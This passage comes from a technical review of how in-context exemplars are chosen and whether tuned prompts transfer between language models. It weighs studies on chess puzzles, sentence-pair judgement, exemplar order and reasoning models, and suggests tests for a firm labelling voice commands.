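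The simplest explanation is that the selector finds exemplars that resemble the query, which an ordinary encoder could do as well. In one example from LLM-R, the query is a tweet by someone who expects to fail a maths exam, and the retrieved exemplar is another tweet about failing a maths exam, with the same label. With the largest GPT-3, nearest neighbours also beat Wang, Zhu and colleagues' fixed set by almost 10 points on one of the hate-speech tasks. But resemblance can't explain why a fixed set works at all, because the same four exemplars go with every query. Resemblance can also mislead, as in an example from Iter and colleagues where the query was whether the Tour de France is different every year. The nearest neighbour was a question about French schools under Napoleon, with the answer "Lycées". The cross-entropy method chose a question about China's population, with the answer "No",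 which at least shows that the answer should be yes or no.

Each of the three explanations is probably right for some tasks. Copying has the best support for labels like the firm's, and task identification has the best support for tasks with a few fixed labels.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The firm could run three tests on its closed model, each changing one thing about the exemplars. In the first, it removes from each test command's pool every exemplar whose label has the same pattern as the correct answer, then compares the selector with BM25 again. In the second, it gives each command the exemplars that the selector chose for a different command. In the third, it picks pairs of exemplars that an encoder rates as equally close to the command but that the selector scored very differently, and puts one of each pair in the prompt.

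| Test | If the target copies structure | If exemplars identify the task | If resemblance is what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove matching patterns | the selector's lead mostly disappears | the lead remains | the lead remains |
| Swap exemplars between commands | accuracy falls | accuracy stays the same | accuracy falls |
| Hold closeness fixed | high-scoring exemplars win | high-scoring exemplars win | no difference |

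The swap test is the easiest and the most directly useful. It takes 500 extra calls on a test set of 500 and no new retrieval. If accuracy holds up, the firm can drop retrieval, put one fixed set in every prompt and pay the lower rate for stored text. If accuracy falls and the first test shows that missing patterns are the cause, the firm would do better to improve the pool by labelling a few commands for every structure its customers use.

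## Results across model families and vendors

In most tests on closed models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, researchers have moved whole prompts from one model to another. They tune a prompt on one model by rewriting the instructions, adding exemplars or both, and then give the same text to models from other vendors.

Tests of tuned instructions on other models apply only partly to the firm's case. A program that rewrites instructions usually works from one model's mistakes, so it may add advice that another model doesn't need. Retrieved exemplars are the firm's own commands with correct labels, and no model wrote them. They also change with every command, so an unsuitable exemplar affects only the commands that retrieve it, while an unsuitable sentence in a fixed prompt affects every answer. Tuned instructions can therefore fail on a new model where retrieved exemplars would still work. Results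 for fixed sets of exemplars are more relevant, although they don't cover retrieval.

### Chess puzzles

The widest of these tests is in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which split 1,118 chess puzzles from the website Lichess equally between tuning and testing. For each position, a model received the board layout as a line of text, the side to move and a list of the legal moves, and had to return the best move. Each puzzle required one to five moves and counted as solved only if the model got them all right.

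Six optimisers tuned prompts for eight models, starting each time from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. Some optimisers added solved puzzles as exemplars, some rewrote the instruction, and some did both. A ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the new instructions.

For the transfer test, Lesort and colleagues took each model's best prompt and ran it three times on each of the other seven models. GPT-5.6 Luna was only a target, because its best prompt was the original one. That left 49 pairs of source and target models. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

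The prompt that transferred best was tuned on Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models. Jev doesn't write text but picks one option from a list, here the legal moves, and it solved 7.3% of the puzzles with the original prompt. Its tuned prompt raised the scores of all seven other models by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. A gain of 0.18 points is one puzzle out of 559, so some of these gains may be luck. The largest gain, about 17 puzzles, took DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%. The published averages and spreads imply that no prompt tuned on DeepSeek itself scored above about 16.6% on that model. Excluding Jev's prompt, transfers between models produced 24 gains, 16 losses and two ties, which could easily be chance.

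Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained more than 7 points from its own prompt, the largest gain in the study from a model's own prompt, but the same prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The averages and spreads indicate that Jev's prompt came from GEPA, an optimiser in which a language model reads failed answers and mostly rewrites the instructions, and that Flash Lite's came from one of three optimisers that add solved puzzles to the prompt.

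The loss of accuracy may come from using exemplars in chess at all, rather than from picking them on one model and using them on another, because several models also lost accuracy with solved puzzles picked on their own answers. The solved puzzles were the same for every question, and knowing the winning move in one position is little help in finding it in another. Exemplars are more informative in a labelling task, where the label of "phone Omar's brother" is a good guide to the label of "call Zoey's wife".

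The way Lesort and colleagues picked the prompts may also inflate the results. They chose each source prompt by its highest score in a single run on the test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. A prompt that happened to suit these 559 puzzles would score well on its own model and probably on others too. Their significance tests don't correct for this, because they compare three runs of one prompt with three runs of another, which accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of puzzles. By these tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 27B, Jev and Claude Haiku 4.5 each improved significantly with at least one other model's prompt. Haiku gave identical answers in every run, so any gain counted as significant for it.

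### Judging pairs of sentences

Chlenski and colleagues moved system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, between eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The questions came from a difficult part of the ANLI dataset, chosen to leave room for improvement. The researchers ran GEPA separately for each model, then tested each resulting prompt on all the other models, using 400 questions each time.

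On average, accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with the recipient's ordinary system prompt. The two prompts produced the same answer 90.4% of the time, so in a typical pair of models about 38 of the 400 answers changed, for a net loss of five or six correct ones. A loss that small could be chance in any single pair. The average over all 110 pairs is more reliable, but less so than if the pairs were independent, because they share eleven prompts and one set of questions. Moving a prompt from model A to model B also had a different effect from moving B's prompt to A.

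### From DeepSeek to GPT-4.1

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, compare borrowed prompts on GPT-4.1 with prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 itself. Their optimiser, GRACE, gives a language model three failed and three successful answers and has it write a better instruction. GRACE keeps the instruction only if it raises accuracy on a validation set. After five rejections in a row, the language model shortens and generalises the current instruction, and the search continues from there.

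Shi and colleagues tuned instructions for five reasoning tasks on DeepSeek-V3 and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1. They also ran GRACE on GPT-4.1 directly. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Starting prompt | Tuned on DeepSeek-V3 | Tuned on GPT-4.1 | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a shape from drawing code | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 | 17% |
| Finding translation errors | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 65% |
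| Spotting sarcasm | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 | 0% |
| Recommending films | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 77% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 | −47% |
| Average | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 30% |

The shape task greatly lowers the overall share, which is 45% without it. The zero for sarcasm means little, because native tuning gained only two questions out of 95. On the belief task, GPT-4.1 got 18 more of the 400 questions wrong with the borrowed instruction than with the untuned prompt. Llama-3.3-70B gained 7.2 points on average from the same instructions, and DeepSeek-V3 itself gained 16.7.

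The native scores are probably slightly too high, because Shi and colleagues report the best test result among the prompts that did well in validation. This bias makes the shares slightly too low, but it is unlikely to explain an average gap of 13.6 points.

GPT-4.1 did better with exemplars that nobody had tuned for it than with DeepSeek's instructions. Shi and colleagues took the exemplars, which included written-out reasoning, from earlier work. With them, GPT-4.1 averaged 83.5%, 3.3 points more than with DeepSeek's instructions, and scored 75% on the shape task. If instructions transfer poorly to a model, that is therefore no reason to expect exemplars to fail on it.

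### Exemplars cut to a minimum

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) moved exemplars between models on a task that resembles the firm's. A model has to break a request for a Python function into numbered constraints and join them in a logical expression. They started with 1,749 characters of exemplars and kept deleting pieces as long as the model's output on two test inputs stayed the same. They did this separately for six open-weight models, with 8 to 72 billion weights, and the resulting versions were 65% shorter on average.

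They then gave each model's version to the other five, making 30 pairs. At a temperature of zero, 22 pairs produced usable output, which matched the output from the full exemplars 78.1% of the time. Counting the eight failures as zero lowers the average to 57%. At a temperature of 0.5, 28 pairs produced usable output, and the average with failures included was 70%.

Very short versions transferred poorly to other models. Llama-3.3-70B's version at temperature zero had only about 29 tokens, and other models using it matched the full output less than half the time. Gemma-2-9B's version had about 90 tokens and scored 96.7% on the other five models. Qwen-2.5-32B's version at temperature zero had about 63 tokens and failed on every other model, even the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, but its version at temperature 0.5 had about 97 tokens and averaged 93.4% on the other models.

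The identifiers for each example and the text of the constraints survived most often. Notes explaining how one example related to the next mostly disappeared. This is consistent with models copying the structure of a label, but the evidence is thin because all the scores come from repeated runs on the same two inputs.

The firm could trim its exemplars to save money. Forty exemplars add two cents to each command, and a 65% cut would save 1.3 cents of that. The firm should test each cut on the closed model, because the small model and the closed model may rely on different parts of the exemplars.

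### Why the verdicts differ

| Source | What moved | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesort and colleagues | the best of up to 18 tuned prompts per model, with instructions, solved puzzles or both | a one-sentence instruction | 31 gains, 16 losses, 2 ties |
| Chlenski and colleagues | a system prompt from one tuning run | the ordinary system prompt | 1.4 points lower on average |
| Shi and colleagues | tuned instructions | the task's usual instruction | 5.9 points higher for GPT-4.1, 7.2 for Llama |
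| Alfageeh and colleagues | shortened exemplars | output from the full exemplars | 22 of 30 pairs usable at temperature zero |

The tests measure different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Alfageeh and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the new model reproduces the earlier output, so the best possible result is no change. The other three studies test whether accuracy improves.

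The results also depend on the baseline. GPT-4.1's gain of 5.9 points becomes a loss of 3.3 when the baseline is the exemplars that include reasoning. A one-sentence instruction, like the one in the chess test, is easy to beat because almost any sensible advice might improve the results.

The chess and ANLI tests both used GEPA, so the optimiser alone can't explain why chess had more gains than losses while ANLI had a small average loss. The difference may be partly due to the amount of searching. A GEPA run on the chess puzzles scored about 3,400 answers, while the ANLI runs took 20 steps with batches of 20 questions. A short search is more likely to fix mistakes specific to a few questions than to find advice that works generally.

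The tasks also differ in how much a prompt can teach. Borrowed instructions raised the film recommendation score from 75% to 92%, perhaps because the starting prompt didn't make clear what counts as a good recommendation. ANLI's three labels are easy to explain, but its questions require difficult reasoning, which a new system prompt may not improve. The firm's commands are closer to the film task in this respect, since a model can't guess the notation and any good exemplar shows some of it.

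### Order, wording and layout

An exemplar order that works well on one model may not work well on another. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6%, about chance, on the next size down. They also ranked the orders on each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights was 0.05.

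That low correlation partly reflects how little order affected the larger model's accuracy. On film reviews, its accuracy averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the orders were nearly tied and their ranking is mostly noise. With only 24 orders, the correlation also has a standard error of about 0.2. An order chosen on the small model didn't help the large one here, but even the best order could have helped only slightly. On a harder task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the large model's standard deviation was 7.3 points, so a good order could have helped more.

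Lu and colleagues noticed that bad orders tend to make a model give nearly every input the same label. They used this to find good orders without labelled data. For each order, they recorded how often the model predicted each label on a set of unlabelled texts, then calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵥ · log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of texts that get label v, and a higher H means a more even spread. If one order leads the model to label 95% of reviews positive, H is 0.20. If another leads it to label 55% positive, H is 0.69, so the second order is probably the better choice. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works through any API. It suits tasks with a few labels that occur about equally often, so it doesn't suit the firm's commands, which have 117 intents.

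Newer models are still sensitive to the order of exemplars. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, one of them closed. For each task, it drew ten random sets of exemplars and tried each set in ten orders. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. For the closed model, GPT-5-nano, order had the larger effect, at 2.3 points against 2.0, though some of that may be random variation between runs. The best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another set. The paper didn't test whether an order that works well for one model also works well for another.

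Shuffling the exemplars that GenICL retrieved had a smaller effect, probably because lucky and unlucky orders largely cancel out when every query has its own exemplars. A fixed prompt uses the same order for every query, so a firm that uses one should choose the order by testing on the closed model itself. On classification tasks, Li and colleagues needed 16 to 32 orders to get within 2% of the best order's accuracy, and using more than about 250 validation questions added little. That comes to 4,000 to 8,000 calls for a gain of perhaps three points. Searching for a better order is probably not worthwhile with retrieved exemplars.

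A prompt optimised on one model can work on others even when it makes no sense to people. In *RLPrompt* (2022), a program searched for short strings of words that improved one model's results. The best strings were often gibberish, but they also worked on other models, including larger ones and ones of a different design. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a similar result with closed models. The researchers optimised 100 prompts on Vicuna, an open-weight model, until most were unreadable, then had GPT-4 judge other models' responses to them. For every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the prompts got the top rating.

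The search method affects how well a prompt transfers. *DP-OPT* (2023) reports a 6.9% loss of accuracy for prompts that the researchers tuned as lists of numbers and then converted to the nearest words. Such prompts depend on how the source model represents words internally, which other models don't share. The alternative was to have a language model write instructions in ordinary language and keep the one that gave the training answers the highest log-probability. Exemplars from the firm's pool are already in ordinary language, so they avoid this problem.

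None of these experiments isolates the effect of layout, meaning the brackets, line breaks and words that mark where an input ends and an output begins. The chess puzzles suggest one way layout could affect transfer. With the original prompt, 9.0% of the moves from Meta's Muse Spark were illegal, and some illegal moves were formatting errors. Jev can't make an illegal move because it only picks from the list of legal moves. Clearer formatting instructions could therefore raise Muse Spark's score and leave Jev's unchanged. The firm can compare two layouts on 200 commands by making 400 calls to the target model.

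### Size, family, training data and chat tuning

When a prompt does not transfer from a small open-weight model to a large closed one, any of several differences between the models could be the cause. Some older experiments on exemplars allow comparisons between target models that differ in fewer ways.

| Targets compared | Roughly the same | Different | Gain in points for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
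| GPT-3 with 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B weights | family | size | 2.9, 4.5, 2.4 and 2.9 over nearest neighbours |
| GPT-3 and Codex | size and original training | further training on code | 8.8 and 5.2 over BM25 |
| Davinci and text-davinci-001 | original model | fine-tuning to follow instructions | 3.0 and 2.3 over no exemplars |
| GPT-3 6.7B, GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA | size | family and training data | 6.9, 3.9, 1.9 and 1.2 over random exemplars |

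Model size made no consistent difference to the gains within the GPT-3 series. Codex gained less than GPT-3, but it also started with higher scores, so its training on code may have left less room for the exemplars to help. Fine-tuning changed which tasks the exemplars helped with more than it changed the overall gain. Text-davinci-001 gained far more than Davinci on reading comprehension but got worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing chat tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

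The differences are largest in the last row, but those four models differ in both architecture and training data, and LLaMA's result is doubtful because of the prompt format. The comparison can't show which of these caused the differences.

Recent work doesn't separate the causes much better. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports results on closing brackets in the right order, using a prompt tuned on a model called Flash. The prompt raised the larger Pro model's score from 72.5% to 80%, while Flash reached 91%. A larger target can evidently benefit from a smaller model's prompt and still score lower with it than the smaller model does. However, this is a single task, and Pro might have done much better with a prompt tuned on Pro.

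*CoT-X* (2025) gave one model's written reasoning to another model to use in its answer. Pairs from the same family did best, and model size had a separate effect. Both families tested, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, are open-weight, so the results don't cover closed models. They are also only a hint that family matters for exemplars, because the reasoning was about the question being answered, while an exemplar is about a different question.

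Alfageeh and colleagues report that model family explains 91% of the variation in how far a model's exemplars could shrink, compared with 54% for size. But they treated each of their six models as its own family, even the two Llamas and the two Qwens. With two runs per model, the 91% mostly shows that runs of the same model resemble each other. The chess study can't show whether family matters either, because only one of its 49 pairs joins models from the same vendor.

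The firm therefore has little basis for preferring a selector from one family over another. It usually can't choose one with training data similar to the target's anyway, because vendors rarely disclose what their closed models were trained on. Trying two selectors from different developers would take one extra round of scoring on its own hardware and 500 more calls to the target.

### When the vendor changes the model

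A result on a closed model describes the system behind the API on the day of the test. That system may include a hidden system prompt. The selector doesn't receive this prompt, so the firm scores exemplars in one context and uses them in another. In the ANLI experiment, replacing one reasonable system prompt with another changed about one answer in ten, which gives some idea of how much such text can matter. A vendor could cause changes on that scale by revising its hidden prompt, without changing the model's weights, and the firm would have no direct way to find out.

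Vendors can also update the model itself without changing its name. Lesort and colleagues list the identifiers they used for nine models, and only those for Jev and DeepSeek V4 Pro include a date. They ran the original prompt on three dates, and the standard deviation of the scores was at most 1.5 points. A large change during the study is therefore unlikely, but someone who repeats the study a year later under the same names may be testing different models.

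The firm can watch for unannounced changes to the model by sending the same 200 commands with the same exemplars every week. It should compare the answers and not just the accuracy, since an update can correct some answers and break as many others. If two runs on the same day differ in 8 answers, but this week's run differs from last week's in 30, the model has probably changed, even if it still gets the same number right. The firm should then repeat the comparison between BM25's exemplars and the selector's, which takes 1,000 calls on 500 commands.

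Vendors eventually withdraw their models. OpenAI ended general access to the Codex models used in the early experiments in March 2023, and shut down the original GPT-3 models and text-davinci-003 in January 2024. Outside researchers can still download GPT-Neo and GPT-J and repeat the part of the work that used them, but they can no longer check the gains on GPT-3, add the native scores that most of those experiments lacked, or find out whether Codex did as well with GPT-Neo's exemplars as with its own.

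## Whether the choice of exemplars still matters for recent models

Choosing exemplars improved results most on models that vendors have since withdrawn. Newer models get more queries right without any exemplars, so there are fewer errors for well-chosen exemplars to fix.

### Headroom

Choosing exemplars can change the result only for queries that the model gets right with some exemplars and wrong with others. Let ρ(q) be the share of random exemplar sets with which the model answers query q correctly. Accuracy with random exemplars is the average of ρ(q) over all queries. Accuracy with a perfect choice is the share of queries for which at least one available set works. The difference between these two accuracies is the *headroom*. If three queries have a ρ of 1, 0.5 and 0, random exemplars give 50% on average and a perfect choice gives 67%, with the whole gain coming from the second query.

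Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, estimated ρ on five classification tasks with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B. For each test query, they tried 1,000 random sets with one exemplar per label. The tasks were to identify the type of a question (TREC), the sentiment of a film review on a two-step (SST-2) or five-step (SST-5) scale, the topic of a news story (AG News), and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many points accuracy would rise if every query in the middle group were classified correctly.

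| Task | Model | Right with 75% of sets or more | Right with 10% to 75% | Right with under 10% | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Llama | 64.4% | 28.1% | 7.4% | 16.0 |
| TREC | Qwen | 73.2% | 18.1% | 8.7% | 9.4 |
| SST-2 | Llama | 94.0% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 0.3 |
| SST-2 | Qwen | 92.1% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 2.4 |
| SST-5 | Llama | 43.7% | 17.9% | 38.4% | 11.6 |
| SST-5 | Qwen | 43.7% | 15.2% | 41.1% | 8.1 |
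| AG News | Llama | 81.5% | 6.6% | 11.9% | 4.2 |
| AG News | Qwen | 78.1% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 4.7 |
| MNLI | Llama | 62.9% | 11.2% | 25.8% | 7.5 |
| MNLI | Qwen | 84.1% | 6.0% | 9.9% | 3.6 |

On SST-2, more than 90% of queries succeed with almost any exemplars, so no selector could help much. SST-5 has many queries that almost never succeed with random exemplars.

Llama can answer some of those queries correctly when the exemplars are retrieved. On AG News, it answered 90.7% of queries correctly with exemplars from UPRISE's retriever, which is more than the first two groups combined. Retrieval helps much more on the firm's kind of task. On MTOP, GPT-3 did far better with BM25's exemplars than with random ones, because a random set rarely contains the right label structure.

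The firm should therefore estimate its headroom with retrieved exemplars. It could run 200 commands through the target under five retrieval rules, which takes 1,000 calls. A better choice of exemplars could fix the commands that come out right under some rules and wrong under others. Running one rule five times would show how many of these mixed results are only run-to-run variation.

### What selectors gain on open models

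Wang, Yang and colleagues built DiSP, a selector that looks for an exemplar set that is likely to work, rather than the best one. They first run the target model on each training query with 20 random sets and record which succeed. They then train small models to predict how difficult a query is and whether a given set will work for it. For a new query, DiSP draws random sets until it finds one with a good enough prediction, and stops after 10, 20 or 30 tries, depending on the query's predicted difficulty.

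| Exemplars | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| Random | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| BM25 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| UPRISE | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Se² | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| SeDPO | 71.5 | 78.4 |
| DiSP | 77.6 | 82.9 |

The scores are averages over the five tasks. On Llama, the three earlier learned selectors (UPRISE, Se² and SeDPO) scored between 71.5 and 73.6. None beat BM25, and two did worse than random choice. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 150 queries per task, which would make BM25's lead over random choice on Llama about 11 queries out of 750. That is weak evidence that even keyword search helps. Most of the improvement over a prompt without exemplars came from having any exemplars at all.

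A firm whose target model is closed couldn't use DiSP as it stands, because DiSP's predictor uses the target's internal states for the most sensitive queries. Collecting the training data for 16,000 commands would also take 320,000 calls.

The method's lead may not be robust either. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu re-ran DiSP with four exemplars from a shortlist of 20, and it scored below nearest-neighbour selection on three of four open models.

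Wang, Yang and colleagues caution against treating selection mainly as a way to generalise across models, because the difficult queries differ from model to model. On MNLI, 25.8% of queries were nearly hopeless for Llama but only 9.9% for Qwen. If a selector fails a query whatever the exemplars, its scores for that query may be mostly noise, even though a good exemplar could have helped the target. These counts of difficult queries give reason to doubt that selections transfer between models, but they don't test transfer directly.

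Song, Li and Xu ran such a test on larger models accessed through APIs. Their selectors are open decision models, which, like Jev, choose from a list of options. An encoder shortlists exemplars, and the decision model gives the probability that each one would be useful for the query. A small network then learns to imitate those probabilities, so the decision model doesn't have to run for every new query.

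With a decision model of 9 billion weights, this method beat nearest neighbours by 3.0 and 3.7 points on targets with 1 to 2 billion weights, and by 0.4 and 1.7 points on targets with 8 billion. It gained 1.0 point on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.6 on Qwen3.8-Flash, the two API models. Those models already scored 84.0% and 85.6% with nearest neighbours, and with 500 questions per task, gains this small could be chance. A decision model of 4 billion weights gained 1.8 and 1.0 points on the same API models, but its scores for the two are identical on four of the five tasks, so the published table may contain a copying error.

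### When exemplars lower the score

Lesort and colleagues' chess study, which the previous section discussed for transfer between models, also shows how exemplars affected each model's own score. One of their optimisers, BootstrapFewShot, collects training puzzles that the model solved, adds more puzzles labelled with the correct move, and puts them all in the prompt without checking whether they help.

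| Model | Tokens written per move | Original prompt | With solved puzzles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 5.0% | −0.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | none | 7.3% | 7.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 9.5% | +1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 11.1% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 14.6% | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 32.4% | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | 23.2% | −8.5 |
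| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9% | 28.9% | −3.0 |

With exemplars, Flash Lite solved about 34 more of the 559 test puzzles, and Luna solved about 48 fewer. Flash Lite's gain may be partly due to format, because 4.9% of its moves with the original prompt were illegal. The two models that wrote long outputs before giving a move had the largest losses. Two models are too few to show that reasoning caused the losses, but the possibility matters to the firm because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra always reason.

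Another optimiser in Lesort and colleagues' study avoided the damage to Luna with a simple check. It tries 16 sets of exemplars on training puzzles and keeps the original prompt if none beats it. For Luna, it kept the original prompt in all three runs. On Flash Lite, it reached 33.2%. The firm can get the same protection by including a prompt with no exemplars among the candidates it tests on the target.

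Closed models show smaller effects on ordinary classification. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four exemplars typically raised GPT-5.2's scores by 1 to 3%, and by almost 4% on more subjective tasks such as spotting sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, though it lost about 4% on TREC when it answered directly.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, found bigger changes on 200 AG News stories, but mainly for open models. Two exemplars raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1, an accuracy measure that here gives each topic equal weight, from 0.53 to 0.87 and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.91 to 0.64. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.03 to 0.04. Two exemplars can show at most two of the four topics, so a different pair might have given different results. Some of the harm they first measured on Llama 3.3 came from their scoring program, which missed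 labels that the model had put inside a sentence. The firm's scoring program could make the same mistake if exemplars change how the target formats its answers.

### Models that reason before they answer

The clearest evidence that exemplars can make reasoning models less accurate comes from exemplars with written-out solutions. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, the researchers retrieved similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with long solutions. One exemplar lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one exemplar lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%.

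They trace the losses to copying and to a failure to carry over the method. In one question, chairs must be filled so that nobody has neighbours on both sides, which rules out three occupied chairs in a row. The retrieved exemplar ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model copied this rule but skipped the useful part of the exemplar, its method of listing every forbidden combination.

Accuracy improved when the model could not see the exemplar during its final attempt. The model first compares the exemplar with the new question and notes which methods might apply, then solves the question from those notes alone. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% with no exemplars to 48%, and o1-mini's by 2.7 points. The procedure needs several model calls per question, so it suits difficult problems better than voice commands.

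More exemplars can help reasoning models, at least when there are already many. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked solutions as exemplars. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B improved from 66.2% with 16 exemplars to 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. This is consistent with the losses on AIME, because a model could do better with 128 exemplars than with 16 and still do best with none.

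Adding exemplars raised the score of GPT-5.2, the closed model in the same study, from 80.5% to 85.7% on detective stories but did not improve its score on geometry. The order of the exemplars also affected its scores. Chung and colleagues used an encoder to turn each solution into a point, then arranged the solutions so that the path through the points had few sharp turns. This raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 76.0% to 81.2% with 16 exemplars, but by only 0.2 points with 128.

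Two of their findings count against letting a small model choose or write worked solutions. Retrieving similar problems gave worse results on mathematics and detective stories than retrieving dissimilar ones, because problems that look alike may need different methods. Models also did better with their own solutions than with those from a stronger model, even when some of these had wrong answers. This advantage was smaller for the more capable models.

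The firm's exemplars contain only a command and its label, and the firm often wants the model to copy the label's structure. There is less evidence on such short exemplars. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would perform better. Adding the same three exemplars to every prompt changed its accuracy by +0.2 points at low reasoning effort, −0.6 at medium and −0.7 at high. These small changes suggest that the exemplars made little difference.

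Stronger models may also be less sensitive to poor exemplars. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles after adding distracting text to the exemplars and shuffling the premises, but leaving the answers correct. Qwen2.5-14B lost 9.3% on the hard puzzles and Qwen2.5-72B lost 4.9%, while stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their normal scores. If poor exemplars do little damage, a selector that avoids them is less useful.

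Vendors' advice on reasoning models has been similar. Wang, Liang and colleagues report that DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without exemplars because they might lower its scores, and that OpenAI advised against prompts that spell out chains of reasoning in its guide for the o-series. Both predate the current models, and OpenAI's advice concerns written-out reasoning, not short labelled examples. The firm should read the current guide for its target model, but it will learn more from a test with no exemplars.

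### Prompts with hundreds of exemplars

A long prompt makes selection less important because a large random sample already covers much of the task. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared random choice with four other ways of choosing 64 exemplars: by similarity to the query, for variety, from easy to hard, and only hard ones. The tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. Only 18 of the 216 comparisons showed a significant gain over random choice, and chance alone would produce between 5 and 11. The main exception was classification, where choosing for variety gave a significant gain in 6 of 15 cases. Choosing by similarity helped when the prompt contained only a few exemplars.

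In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested up to 200 exemplars with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash. As they added exemplars, random selection became nearly as good as selection by similarity for judging sentence pairs, solving maths problems and choosing software tools. It still lagged on a version of TREC with 50 labels, where adding random exemplars was still improving accuracy at 200, while adding similar ones had barely helped beyond the first 50. The firm's task has 117 intents, so it probably resembles this version of TREC more than the other three tasks.

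One solution was to begin the prompt with a large fixed set of random exemplars, which the vendor can store, and end it with the 20 exemplars most similar to the query. This beat random choice and matched or beat the best alternative.

At GPT-6 Astra's rates, the firm could use this design for about what it already pays. At 50 tokens per exemplar, 180 stored exemplars cost 0.9 cents per command and 20 fresh ones cost 1 cent, for a total of 1.9 cents before any storage charge. Forty fresh exemplars cost 2 cents. The small model could choose the 20 fresh exemplars, but neither study tested a retriever trained on another model's scores, so it is unknown how much this would improve on choosing by similarity alone, if at all.

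### Where selection still pays

**Unusual output formats.** The best evidence is still the early work on GPT-3 and Codex, where exemplars chosen using GPT-Neo clearly beat those chosen using BM25 on structured labels. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) supports part of the explanation, finding that exemplars mainly show capable models how to lay out an answer. When the researchers corrected the layout before marking, even LLaMA3.2-3B did best with no exemplars. A few fixed exemplars can teach a simple layout, so selection should matter most when the format has many variants, as the firm's does. There is still no test of selected exemplars on such labels with a closed model from 2026.

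A firm's private conventions, such as its internal codes, aren't in a model's training data, so exemplars can give even a very capable model information it lacks. The nearest evidence comes from *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), which placed fruit words on made-up graphs and had the model name the word two steps to the right. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 exemplars, and its gains were larger than it could have achieved by ruling out wrong words. Exemplars can therefore still teach a recent closed model something new, but the paper varied only their number, so it didn't test whether a selector would help.

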